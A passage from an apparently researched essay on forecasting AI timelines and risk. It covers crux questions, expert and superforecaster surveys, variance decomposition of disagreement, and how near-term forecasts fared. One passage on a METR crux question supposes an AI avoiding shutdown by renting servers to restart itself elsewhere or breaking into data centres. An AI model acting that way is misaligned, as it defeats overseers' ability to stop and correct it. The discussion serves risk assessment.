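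| Three of five named AI alignment researchers say they have halved their risk estimates | 20% / 3% | 6% / 0.1% | 32% / 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% / 5% | 28% / 1% | 17% / 0.02% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 0.2% | 19% / 0.12% |
| AI can reliably write over 10,000 lines of code without a bug | 65% / 70% | 25% / 0.12% | 16% / 0.12% |
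| AI solves the Collatz conjecture, or an open Hilbert or Millennium Prize problem | 10% / 20% | 20% / 0.12% | 24% / 0.1% |

For the concerned group, the question with the highest value of information by 2030 was whether alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems follow human intentions, would become less worried. It scored 2.4% of the maximum. For the sceptics, it was whether superforecasters would become more worried, which scored 1.2%. Each side would learn most from a change of mind among people like themselves. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mainly because such a change would show that surprising new evidence had appeared. If so, these questions stand in for evidence the forecasters haven't thought of, and they don't help anyone decide what to investigate.

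The two groups' other top questions did not overlap either. Concerned participants wanted to know about war between major powers and solutions to the alignment problem, while sceptics wanted to know about lethal technologies and AI interfering in elections. Some popular topics had a median score of zero in both groups, including whether US economic growth would average 4% and whether the government would require testing of AI systems.

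Whether the world economy would grow fast by 2070 was the most informative question for the concerned group, at 8.9% of the maximum, but learning the answer would have pushed the two groups further apart. Of the 22 participants, ten thought growth above 15% in a year would mean a higher risk of catastrophe, eight thought it would mean a lower one, and four saw no effect. Some took such growth as a sign of dangerously capable AI and others as a sign that people had learned to control it, so two people can agree that AI will transform the economy soon and still draw opposite conclusions about the danger.

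The question about METR, then called ARC Evals, narrowed disagreement the most. Counting both its ten-minute and one-hour versions, it was the top crux by 2030 for 49 of the 121 possible pairings of a sceptic with a concerned participant. Rosenberg and colleagues work through the pair in the middle of the ranking, whom they call Blake and Yael.

| | Chance of a yes | Risk now | Risk after a yes | Risk after a no |
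|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake (sceptic) | 15% | 0.2% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael (concerned) | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |

Yael and Blake's compromise probability for the crux is about 22%. On the study's measure, learning the answer should remove 5.35% of their disagreement. The researchers convert this to a 1.22-point fall in a 22.7-point gap, but they seem to have just taken 5.35% of the gap. Averaging the two possible gaps directly gives an expected fall of about one point. This small fall depends on Yael thinking a yes is twice as likely as Blake does. If Blake also gave a yes 31.5%, the expected gap would stay at about 22.7 points.

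The answer would narrow the gap mostly by reassuring the concerned side if no such abilities appeared. A yes would alarm sceptics, but they thought it very unlikely. The question was still open when the report came out in March 2024. Both groups thought a no was more likely, but the question can't resolve that way until after 31 December 2030, while it can resolve as yes at any time.

A yes could also be hard to interpret. An AI might "avoid shutdown" by renting servers from several companies and restarting itself elsewhere, or by breaking into well-guarded data centres, which is far harder. One sceptic objected that an AI might barely have the three abilities, and that discovering them would lead people to improve their safeguards. A yes would have reassured some concerned participants, because it would show that evaluators could catch dangerous abilities in time.

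One of the weaker cruxes seems to have come true already. In 2026, AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, which fits the wording of the last question in the table, although the institute left the final decision to a panel. The sceptics had thought this more likely than the concerned group did. Based on the 2023 figures, it should hardly have changed anyone's estimate of the risk.

The participants spent only about ten minutes on that question, and quick answers can be unreliable. When sceptics spent ten minutes on the METR question, their median estimate of the risk if the answer was yes was 0.25%, but when they spent an hour on a slightly reworded version, it was 1%. The groups were also so small that different participants could easily have changed the rankings. The researchers tested this by repeatedly drawing new groups of 11 from the existing participants. The top few questions mostly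 kept their ranks, but the order of many lower ones was largely noise.

### Whether automated research would speed up progress

In August 2025, METR published a pilot survey, run with the Forecasting Research Institute, on a question much closer to timelines. Eight experts with AI forecasting experience and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that the pace of AI progress would at least triple before 2029. They also said how various results from tests of AI's research ability would change their estimates.

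The survey measured progress in effective compute, which combines growth in computing power with improvements in algorithms. If a new model uses twice as much computing power as an old one, and its algorithms need half as much to reach the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. A threefold acceleration meant that effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from the start of 2018.

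The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. If AI did better than human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, the medians would be 20.5% and 18%. The gap would shrink from 12 percentage points to 2.5, almost entirely because the superforecasters would raise their forecasts.

METR concludes that observing whether AI reaches this level would resolve most of the disagreement. The figures support this only if the answer is yes. Superforecasters who would go from 8% to 18% after a yes must go below 8% after a no. If they gave AI a 30% chance of succeeding at the projects, a failure would lower their forecast to about 4%. The experts would stay near 20%, so the gap would grow to about 16 points. This is only a rough guide because it treats each median as one person's forecast, but it shows why a crux needs a forecast for both answers.

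Neither group would have learned much from AI beating human experts on RE-Bench, whose tasks take people about a day, because many already expected this to happen by 2027. Longer projects also test planning and originality, which one participant thought mattered more for speeding up research.

The survey then asked about extreme effects on society, such as the world's energy use doubling or halving within a year. The experts' median was above 18% for each of the four outcomes, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Even a tenfold acceleration would not have closed this gap. Experts generally assumed that a threefold acceleration meant AGI had arrived. Superforecasters were split on this, and they doubted that AGI would have such effects because of physical limits and human intervention. The two groups were therefore partly imagining different scenarios when they answered the same conditional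 question. There were only 18 participants, and some of their answers differed by several factors of ten, so the exact medians could easily have been different. But the 2023 participants had also agreed more about how capable AI would become than about what would happen afterwards.

### The Mathematical Olympiad

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky had looked for a crux of their own in November 2021, while arguing about whether AI progress would be gradual or come in sudden jumps. They settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest of six very hard problems for school students. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would win a gold medal by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Metaculus users also gave about 8%.

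Christiano's first answer had been below 4%, but he raised it after looking at real problems and medal cutoffs. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), he set out both forecasts and added one of his own, a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in any of the contests from 2022 to 2025. The two men later had to clarify their wording because they had at different times meant the end of 2025 and the 2025 contest itself, as Christiano explains in a copy of the prediction market page *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*.

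In July 2025, Google and OpenAI each announced that an experimental language model had solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Yudkowsky had given this at least twice the probability that Christiano had. On this evidence alone, someone who had trusted the two forecasters equally should now favour Yudkowsky by about two to one. A failure would have favoured Christiano by only 92 to 84, so success was always going to be much stronger evidence than failure.

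Christiano had given AI an 8% chance of winning the gold medal it later won. He had also said that a win might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. If AI had not won, his estimate would have fallen only to about 23.7%. He therefore expected to learn very little from the question, and its value of information for him was less than 1% of the maximum.

The medal didn't settle whether progress is gradual or sudden. An AI could have reached that level through several years of steady improvement, and Yudkowsky's 16% still meant he thought gold was unlikely. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the medal was also weaker evidence about AI's abilities than it seemed. The five problems that the models solved happened to be no harder than ones AI could already do. The sixth was much harder than anything an AI had solved, and both models failed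 on it, so Christiano was right to doubt that AI would solve the hardest problem that year. With a harder set of problems, the same models might have missed gold, and Christiano would have won the bet. Fixing the difficulty of the problems in advance would have made the result depend less on which problems the organisers chose.

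## How much of the disagreement comes from each source

To study what divides several hundred people, researchers can use variance decomposition, which splits the spread in their forecasts by source. It can separate disagreement about how fast AI will improve from disagreement about how AI will affect the economy. It can also show how much of the spread comes from each person's own uncertainty rather than from disagreement between people.

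### Uncertainty and disagreement

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and the standard deviation is its square root. Suppose Fay expects AGI in 2035, with a standard deviation of 5 years, and Gus expects it in 2045, with a standard deviation of 10. To combine their views, pick one of them at random and then draw a date from that person's probability curve. Repeated draws will give different dates partly because Fay and Gus are each unsure, and partly because they disagree. The two parts add up exactly:

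total variance = average of each person's own variance + variance of their expected dates

Fay's variance is 25 and Gus's is 100, so the average is 62.5. Their expected dates each lie five years from the midpoint of 2040, which gives a variance of 25. The total is 87.5, of which 71% is their own uncertainty and 29% is disagreement. If their expected dates were 20 years apart instead of ten, the variance from disagreement would quadruple to 100 and make up 62% of the total.

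These percentages don't measure how far apart people's expected dates are. If Fay and Gus kept the same expected dates, ten years apart, but each cut their standard deviation to 2 years, disagreement would rise to 86% of the total.

### Half and half in LEAP

Murphy and colleagues decomposed the variance in forecasts from LEAP's first three surveys by fitting a curve to each expert's 25%, 50% and 75% figures and pooling the curves. Across all the questions where experts gave a range, their own uncertainty made up 49% of the variance and disagreement between them made up 51%. These questions were about quantities in a given year, such as the share of US work hours in which people would use generative AI, and none were about when AGI would arrive.

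The answers to that question show roughly the same split even without fitting curves. For 2030, the middle half of experts gave central estimates from 9% to 30%. The median expert's 25th and 75th percentile estimates were 9% and 28%, so a typical expert's range of uncertainty was about as wide as the spread among experts.

Forecasters disagreed more on this question for later years. The standard deviation of the pooled forecasts rose from 5.7 percentage points for 2025 to 22 for 2030, and the share of the variance due to disagreement rose from 35% to 47%. The standard deviation due to disagreement alone therefore rose from about 3 points to about 15. Disagreement's share of the variance doesn't always rise for later years, though. It fell from 59% for 2030 to 52% for 2040 in forecasts of how much of new drug sales would come from drugs discovered with AI.

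Professional background explained very little of the disagreement. Murphy and colleagues compared computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers, two groups at a time, on every forecast with a clear link to AI progress. Only 32 of the 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. This seems to conflict with the split between laboratories and universities that Field and colleagues found in interviews. But only 20 of LEAP's 76 industry experts worked at one of five leading AI companies, so a difference confined to those companies could easily disappear in the larger group.

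### Splitting the forecasts by AI scenario

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues asked 69 economists, 52 AI specialists from companies and think tanks, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public to forecast the economy under different assumptions about AI. The survey took eight hours on average.

Respondents gave probabilities for three scenarios of what AI can do by the end of 2030. In the slow one, AI handles half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it handles nearly all the jobs that would take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can work in any home or factory. The scenarios required these abilities to be as cheap and reliable as human work, but didn't require firms to have adopted them.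 On average, economists gave the slow scenario 39%, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%.

Respondents then forecast US economic growth, overall and for each scenario. They gave a full range only for their overall forecast and for the rapid scenario. From these, the researchers derived each person's implied forecast for the other two scenarios combined, so the decomposition compares rapid progress with all slower progress.

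The disagreement has four parts. The table shows them for economists' forecasts of growth up to 2030 and for an invented example that the researchers use to explain the method. In the example, one forecaster gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects growth of 8% if it happens and 2% if it doesn't. The other gives it a 10% chance and expects growth of 6% if it happens and 2.4% if it doesn't.

| Source of variance | Invented example | Economists, growth to 2030 |
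|---|---|---|
| Each person's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 7.8% | 78.7% |
| Disagreement about growth within the same scenario | 3.1% | 16.1% |
| Each person's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 78% | 4.9% |
| Disagreement about how likely each scenario is | 11% | 0.3% |

In the invented example, the forecasters disagree mainly about AI, but the real economists disagreed far more about growth within a scenario. Differences between the scenarios, including both uncertainty and disagreement, accounted for only about 5% of the variance.

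The last row depends on two quantities, the effect of rapid progress on growth and the spread in people's probabilities for it:

disagreement about AI progress = (difference in growth)² × variance of the probabilities

In the example, the group's average growth forecast is 5.4 percentage points higher with rapid progress than without it. The variance of the probabilities is 0.0225, so disagreement about the probability of rapid progress accounts for 0.65 of the total variance of 6.05, or 11%. For economists, the published shares imply that the difference between the two average forecasts is only about one percentage point. The economists did disagree about AI, since a quarter of them gave rapid progress less than a 7% chance and another quarter gave it at least 20%. But when rapid progress adds only about one point to growth, even a large disagreement about its probability hardly affects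 a growth forecast.

### Whether the dispute is about AI or the economy

The result contradicts Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025), which compares published forecasts of AI's effect on growth. Cunningham concludes that forecasters differ mainly over how fast AI will improve, rather than over how quickly firms will adopt it or how easily it can replace human services.

The most extreme published figures for AI's economic effects seem to differ because they assume different technology. According to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*, Daron Acemoglu projects that AI will raise US productivity by 0.71% over ten years, while Anton Korinek's scenarios reach growth of 18% a year. Acemoglu was estimating the effects of much more limited AI than Korinek, who was modelling an economy after AGI. Each might accept much of the other's reasoning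 if they assumed the same technology.

Karger and colleagues' respondents held a narrower range of views. No group's median growth forecast for the rapid scenario went above 5.3%, even for the years just before 2050. The researchers also cut off the pooled curves at 10% growth to keep a few outliers from dominating the results, although some respondents expected much more. Rapid progress would have to add about seven percentage points to growth, instead of one, for disagreement about AI progress to matter as much as disagreement about its effects, if the economists' probabilities and other disagreements stayed the same. Among people who expect AGI to bring growth of 20% or 30%, Cunningham could well be right.

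The researchers also had to drop some inconsistent answers. If someone thinks rapid progress is likely and would greatly change growth, their overall forecast has to be wide enough to cover growth with and without rapid progress. When it was too narrow, no forecast for the slower scenarios could make their answers consistent. This removed 7% of the economists' forecasts for 2030 and 22% of the AI specialists'. Inconsistencies were easiest to detect among people who thought rapid progress was both likely and important, so the exclusions probably made disagreement about AI look smaller than it was.

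The mix of professions doesn't explain the conflict. Among AI specialists alone, disagreement about growth within a scenario made up 14.3% of the variance for 2030, and disagreement about the scenarios made up 0.5%. With the economists included, the shares were 15.5% and 0.4%. The study may still have missed the few people with the most extreme expectations, since the final sample included 121 of the 4,866 experts invited.

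The dates matter more, because the growth forecast for 2030 covers 2025 to 2029, while the scenarios describe what AI can do by the end of 2030. AI may not reach the level described until after the forecast period ends, so even a correct forecast could show little effect from rapid progress.

Growth forecasts for 2045 to 2049 avoid this problem. Economists' disagreement within a scenario made up 19.4% of the variance in these forecasts, and disagreement about the scenarios still made up only 0.3%. But the scenarios stop in 2030, so the study can count disagreement about AI timelines as disagreement about the economy. For example, two economists could both assume slow progress until 2030, with one expecting AGI in 2035 and the other in 2080. Their growth forecasts for the late 2040s would be very different.

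Respondents could also interpret the same scenario differently. One person might picture AI that barely meets the description of rapid progress, and another might picture AI far beyond it. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this, but think the effect was small. When respondents departed from the description in their written reasons, they mostly did so in the same way, assuming faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics. Merging the slow and moderate scenarios also hides some disagreement about AI, but probably only about 1% of the total variance on a rough calculation, because economists' median growth forecasts for the two scenarios differ by only 0.6 points.

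Some of the evidence for a real dispute about economics doesn't depend on the decomposition. Asked to assume the same rapid AI progress by 2030, a quarter of the AI specialists expected economic growth of about 3% or less in the late 2040s, and another quarter expected 10% or more. Some of this gap must come from different expectations about AI after 2030, but respondents were already assuming AI that surpasses people at most tasks. In a shorter version of the survey, given to LEAP's panel in February 2026, the median economist put the chance of rapid progress at 20%, compared with 10% in the main study, but economists' median growth forecast for 2030 was 2.5% in both. The sceptics and concerned participants in Rosenberg and colleagues' study likewise agreed that powerful AI would probably exist by 2100 but disagreed about what would follow.

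In a draft essay, *Taking AGI Literally*, Cunningham (2026) admits to having worked on the economics of AI for two years without really asking what would happen if computers could do everything people do. Cunningham now thinks this might happen, and that if it did, "things would go bananas". Many of the economists in Karger and colleagues' study considered a scenario close to this and predicted growth of 3.5%. Economists, at least, disagree widely about what very capable AI would do.

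A cleaner test would specify AI's abilities for the whole forecast period. For example, respondents could assume that from 2035 AI can do every job at a tenth of the human cost, and then forecast growth from 2036 to 2040. If their forecasts still differed widely, different expectations about AI's abilities could hardly be the reason.

This affects timelines whenever the event is economic. Suppose two people both expect AGI in 2035, but one thinks growth will pass 5% three years later and the other thinks it will take 25 years. Their dates for 5% growth would be 2038 and 2060. Someone comparing those dates might conclude that one person has short AI timelines and the other has long ones, and try to settle the disagreement with evidence about AI's abilities. Such evidence might change both dates, but it would do little to narrow the gap between them.

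### The reasons forecasters write down

Variance decomposition shows where people differ but not why, so both projects also collected rationales. LEAP's participants wrote 1.7 million words in the first three surveys, more than 600,000 of them from experts and superforecasters. For each question, Murphy and colleagues compared the rationales behind high and low forecasts to find where they differed.

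Karger and colleagues describe a more mechanical procedure. One language model extracted the main reasons from the rationales, and the researchers checked and adjusted the list by hand. A second model then tagged each mention of a reason so the researchers could count how often different groups gave it.

LEAP's experts who expected rapid progress often pointed to companies' steady gains from increasing computing power, data and model size. One cited METR's time horizon, reasoning that AI would be doing weeks or months of work by the late 2020s. Many also expected AI to speed up its own development. Those who expected slow progress mentioned shortages of energy and good training data, and the cost of computing power. Many of them thought even the moderate scenario would require a fundamentally new kind of AI. Field and colleagues heard much the same reasons in their interviews.

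The two sides often drew opposite conclusions from the same events. One expert wrote that progress since ChatGPT's release didn't justify expecting rapid progress over the next five years, while another thought the same period had brought immense changes. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, optimists extrapolated from recent jumps in the best score, while pessimists thought the fastest gains were over and scores would soon level off. Past results can't settle this because an exponential curve and the early part of an S-shaped one look almost the same.

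Karger and colleagues report that economists explaining their growth forecasts wrote mostly about the economy. They mentioned the decades it took for electricity and personal computers to raise productivity, the time needed to build power stations and data centres, and pressures such as trade wars and an ageing population. Respondents whose growth forecasts were in the top fifth wrote more about scientific breakthroughs, and some doubted that GDP would still mean much in such a world. The researchers see the economists' reasons as further evidence that the dispute is about economics. But people asked to explain a growth forecast will naturally write about growth, and they might have given different reasons if asked about AGI.

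### Why a stated reason may not be the cause

People write rationales to explain their numbers, but they may have reached those numbers through intuition, as Erdil did in 2023, or by deferring to others, as Cotra partly did. A person who writes "energy will be the bottleneck" may have had long timelines for years and only recently found this argument for them. If power became cheap, they might find another argument instead of shortening their timelines.

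Prizes may add to the problem. Both projects reward the best rationales, which gives forecasters a reason to write persuasively. A forecaster who admits to mostly copying a colleague's estimate is unlikely to win.

People also can't report influences they didn't notice. Karger and colleagues suggest that their respondents may have stayed too close to past growth rates because the survey displayed historical data prominently beside the questions. Respondents who expected 2.5% growth would not have listed that display among their reasons. Similarly, LEAP told its experts that people were using generative AI in 2% of US work hours, but a later version of the same research implied about 4%. If some experts multiplied the starting figure by an expected rate of growth, the newer estimate would have doubled their answers without changing their arguments.

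A reason cited mainly by one side isn't necessarily the cause of the disagreement. LEAP asked experts how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Experts who thought this likely often cited a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that his company was close to solving one. Those who thought it unlikely mostly didn't mention the remark. They may not have heard it, or they may have dismissed it as publicity.

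An experiment could test whether a remark caused a panel's high forecasts. Researchers could show the remark to a random half of the panel before anyone answers. If the remark raises forecasts, that half should give higher numbers on average, with the largest effect among people who hadn't heard it before. For broader reasons, such as energy shortages, researchers could ask people for a second forecast that assumes the obstacle is gone. If someone's date barely changes, the obstacle had little effect on the original forecast.

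### Whether other people's disagreement should make you less sure

In an essay for Forethought defending broad timelines, Toby Ord argues that the disagreement among informed people should make each of them less sure. When two equally informed people disagree, each should expect to be wrong about half the time. Many of the people they disagree with also work in different fields and rely on evidence and rules of thumb that no single person can judge well. Ord also points out that every timeline estimate in a 2023 summary by Epoch AI had an 80% range at least 50 years wide.

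Ord suggests that averaging the 2023 curves of Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil is a reasonable option. The decompositions pool forecasts in the same way. Anyone who adopts the pooled curve treats other people's disagreement as their own uncertainty. If Fay gave Gus's curve as much weight as her own, her expected date would move from 2035 to 2040, and her standard deviation would rise from 5 years to about 9.4.

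Pooling forecasts can overstate uncertainty. Both forecasting teams warn that averaging well-calibrated curves produces a poorly calibrated one, usually because the result is too wide. Pooling can also count the same disagreement twice. If Gus has already widened his range because Fay disagrees with him, and Fay then adds his widened range to her own, part of her new uncertainty comes from her own earlier view. Forecasters could avoid this by publishing two estimates, one based only on their own reading of the evidence and another that takes other people's views into account.

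A more basic objection is that vague thresholds create some of the spread. Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountain. Climbers can see from the valley that they will pass through it, but as the mist thickens, they can't agree on when they entered. He wants to forecast the point at which AI changes civilisation, and gives three examples: AI could take over the world if it wanted to, has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or has doubled the pace of technological progress. These could happen many years apart. One reader objected that these thresholds are also vague, so people may still be arguing long afterwards about whether AI has reached them.

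Experts interpreted LEAP's mathematics question differently despite its careful wording. Those who gave high probabilities tended to count any real speed-up of a mathematician's work as substantial help, while those who gave low probabilities applied the written rule, which required that the solution probably couldn't have been produced without AI. Some of the latter group also thought the prize committee's waiting period of at least two years ruled out an early date, although the question asked about solving a problem, not winning the prize.

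In an extreme case, vague wording could produce all of the disagreement. Suppose Fay and Gus are both certain that AI will match people at office work in 2030 and at physical work in 2040. If asked when AGI will arrive, Fay says 2030 because she thinks office work is enough, and Gus says 2040 because he thinks AGI must also do physical work. A decomposition would attribute 100% of the variance to disagreement, even though they expect the same future. If Fay followed Ord's advice and widened her range, she would become less sure about something she and Gus already agree on.

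Ord replies that a precise threshold also has drawbacks. The date when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs may depend on a few jobs that people keep for legal or personal reasons, which have little to do with how dangerous or useful AI has become. A planner would still need a second forecast linking that date to the one that matters. Asking everyone for dates for several precise milestones, before averaging their answers, would at least show whether they expect different futures.

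## What happened when the forecasts were checked

Nobody can yet score a forecast that puts AGI in 2031 or 2060, so researchers score the same forecasters on near-term questions, such as what next year's test results or company revenues will be. Someone who gets these right probably understands how fast AI is improving now, but may still be wrong about how far it has to go.

Checking near-term forecasts can help decide between two views only if the views lead to different predictions. *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* have no known strong disagreement about the next few years, so most results from those years would do little to favour either. Results in AI also tend to move together. A forecaster who underestimates how quickly language models will improve will be too low on mathematics, programming and exam questions, so three misses may come from a single mistake.

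### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute designed the XPT partly to find out whether people who are accurate on short-range questions tend to hold particular beliefs about the long run. The 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered questions about AI, nuclear weapons, climate change and pandemics. They worked in teams through four stages, revising their own forecasts and rationales. The institute rewarded participants for accurate forecasts and for rationales that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

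The superforecasters expected AGI late. 80,000 Hours puts their median estimate at a 25% chance by 2048 (2047 in its summary table). Hadshar reports their estimates as a 5% chance by 2035, 50% by 2060 and 95% by 2120, so the 25% date is probably an interpolation. Several teams justified late dates by pointing out that people had often predicted AGI too early, and one thought Metaculus users were underestimating the difficulty. Another team warned that most of its own members might be drastically underestimating what AI would soon do.

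By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, published that September, reports how much probability each group had given to the AI results that occurred.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (school to postgraduate exams) | 7.2% | 25% |
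| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The experts gave each of the four actual results two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. If the results were independent, together they would favour the experts by about 65 to one. But all four depend on how fast language models improved, so their combined weight as evidence is much closer to that of a single result.

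The experts' greater accuracy on AI may also come partly from optimism about technology in general. On climate questions, experts again expected faster progress than superforecasters did, but this made them less accurate. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters predicted $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. Individual forecasters were no more accurate than a rule that assumed nothing would change or one that extended the current trend. Many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that moved slowly, which favored both rules. The group's median forecast was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it didn't beat the trend rule.

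The institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-range accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk. The most accurate forecasters were as divided about that risk as everyone else, so a funder couldn't have used short-range accuracy to decide whose estimate to adopt. But few of the 38 questions were about AI, so the institute could have missed a weak correlation.

The exam result is the most relevant to the AGI dates because the XPT's definition of advanced AI required competence at answering questions across many fields, which is roughly what MMLU measures. The superforecasters therefore underestimated progress toward one of the conditions in that definition. Their date could still be right if a harder condition, such as the two-hour Turing test, takes until 2060.

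Forecasters had made the same mistake before. *AI forecasting two years in* describes an earlier set of forecasts of MATH and MMLU scores. By 2022, the scores were far above what most forecasters had thought likely. The AI experts the organiser consulted had underestimated them too.

### A survey of people with short timelines

Around the start of 2025, the publication AI Digest asked its readers to forecast the year ahead. Most of the 421 people who answered came through its newsletter or its posts on X. According to Epoch AI, which analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, 73% had some professional or academic experience of AI, usually five years or less. Half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030 and 90% by 2040. Epoch AI thinks HLMI here included physical work, which the AI Futures Project's definition leaves out.

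| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research, human expert = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 55%, then 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 41% |
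| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Two of the measures have a second starting value because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open. The median FrontierMath forecast of 40% was nearly perfect, but it overstates how accurate the forecasters were because it combines two groups. People who answered before the announcement were about 30% too low, and those who answered afterwards were about 10% too high.

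Forecasters underestimated Cybench scores partly because few of them extended the existing trend. Many also thought companies would avoid reporting high scores on a test of hacking ability, for fear of scrutiny. They expected SWE-bench Verified scores to climb almost to the maximum, as scores on other tests had, but the best models fell a little short of that.

The respondents did worst on revenue. Part of the error came from the survey itself, because its starting figure of $4.7 billion used an August 2024 number for OpenAI. The real total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents reasoned that revenue would double or triple, but it grew nearly fivefold, to $30.4 billion. Tripling the correct starting figure would have given only $19.2 billion. Some respondents also gave ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. For RE-Bench, 87% of these ranges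 contained it, but for revenue only 58% did.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity and 65% for models acting autonomously, and both ratings rose. The median was 30% for help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and that rating rose too. Many respondents had doubted that models could give much practical help to people without expertise.

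Epoch AI then compared people who expected HLMI by 2030 with those who expected it later. The early group had generally predicted higher benchmark scores, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Their average accuracy scores for forecasts on the research benchmarks were −0.014 for the early group and +0.059 for the late one, on a leaderboard running from about −6 to 2. A difference that size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39).

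The result doesn't show whether 2030 or 2038 is the better guess for HLMI. It is even less informative about people who expect HLMI in 2080, because hardly any of them took part.

### How two people can agree on scores and not on dates

Using benchmarks to forecast when AGI will arrive requires estimating when AI will reach a given score and how much work will remain after that. The survey tested only the first estimate. Suppose Hana and Ivo both expect AI to match human experts on RE-Bench during 2025. Hana thinks AI will then need four more years of improvement to run a whole research programme, and Ivo thinks it will need 30. Hana therefore expects automated research in 2029 and Ivo expects it in 2055, and the actual score of 1.13 supports both forecasts equally.

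Epoch AI uses Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil as a real example of disagreement over AI timelines. At the time of their exchange, Lifland's median date for AGI was around 2031, while Erdil had publicly argued that AGI was several decades away. Much of the gap came from their different views of how well benchmark scores reflect progress towards AGI. RE-Bench, for example, gives a model quick feedback on one well-defined problem, while real research at an AI company involves millions of lines of code and many tasks running at once.

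Near-term scores still have some bearing on the dispute, because people who expected HLMI early tended to predict higher scores. They would have had to explain why AI stalled if it had done so in 2025, and Erdil would have to explain why AI's usefulness rose as quickly as its scores if that happens. To test the second estimate, a survey would have to ask about work less like any benchmark, such as how many months of unsupervised work companies will trust AI to do.

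### LEAP's first results

LEAP's experts are more senior than AI Digest's readers and have longer timelines. Their early forecasts of AI ability have mostly been too low, and AI has reached some levels years earlier than they predicted.

At the end of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to predict the best score an AI would reach on the hardest section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems. The median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

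A reader pointed out that this section had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, probably including the three that earlier models had solved between them, since it added only two to the total. The experts' forecast of 14% amounts to about two problems, so they were off by three. The problem set also changes over time, and the question counts the best score on any set, so an unusually easy set can only raise the result. The error is therefore less dramatic than "four years early" suggests, though the experts' forecast was still too low.

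Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, has published his forecasts alongside the group's. He predicted that the best score on FrontierMath would be 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was higher than most of the panel predicted. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% in September 2026.

The panel's forecasts of METR's time horizon became outdated even faster. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long a task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The longest at the start of the survey was 1.5 hours. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. AI had made most of the predicted gain with more than seven months left in the year. Todd had forecast six hours,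 and in October he thought that was on track.

Most panelists also expected people to use AI for about 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%. The low starting figure that the institute gave them may have contributed to the error, as AI Digest's starting figure did for the revenue forecasts.

The largest known miss was in an AI Impacts survey from December 2024, in which conference authors gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. OpenAI published an AI's solution to one, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems, according to Todd. He had forecast a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem by the end of 2027. He had expected a bigger gap between finding answers that mathematicians already know,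 as in FrontierMath, and having new ideas.

### Todd's comparison of the groups

Todd used these results, among others, to compare how well different groups had predicted the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Someone who allowed six to 18 months for a development the leaders promised in six would have done well.

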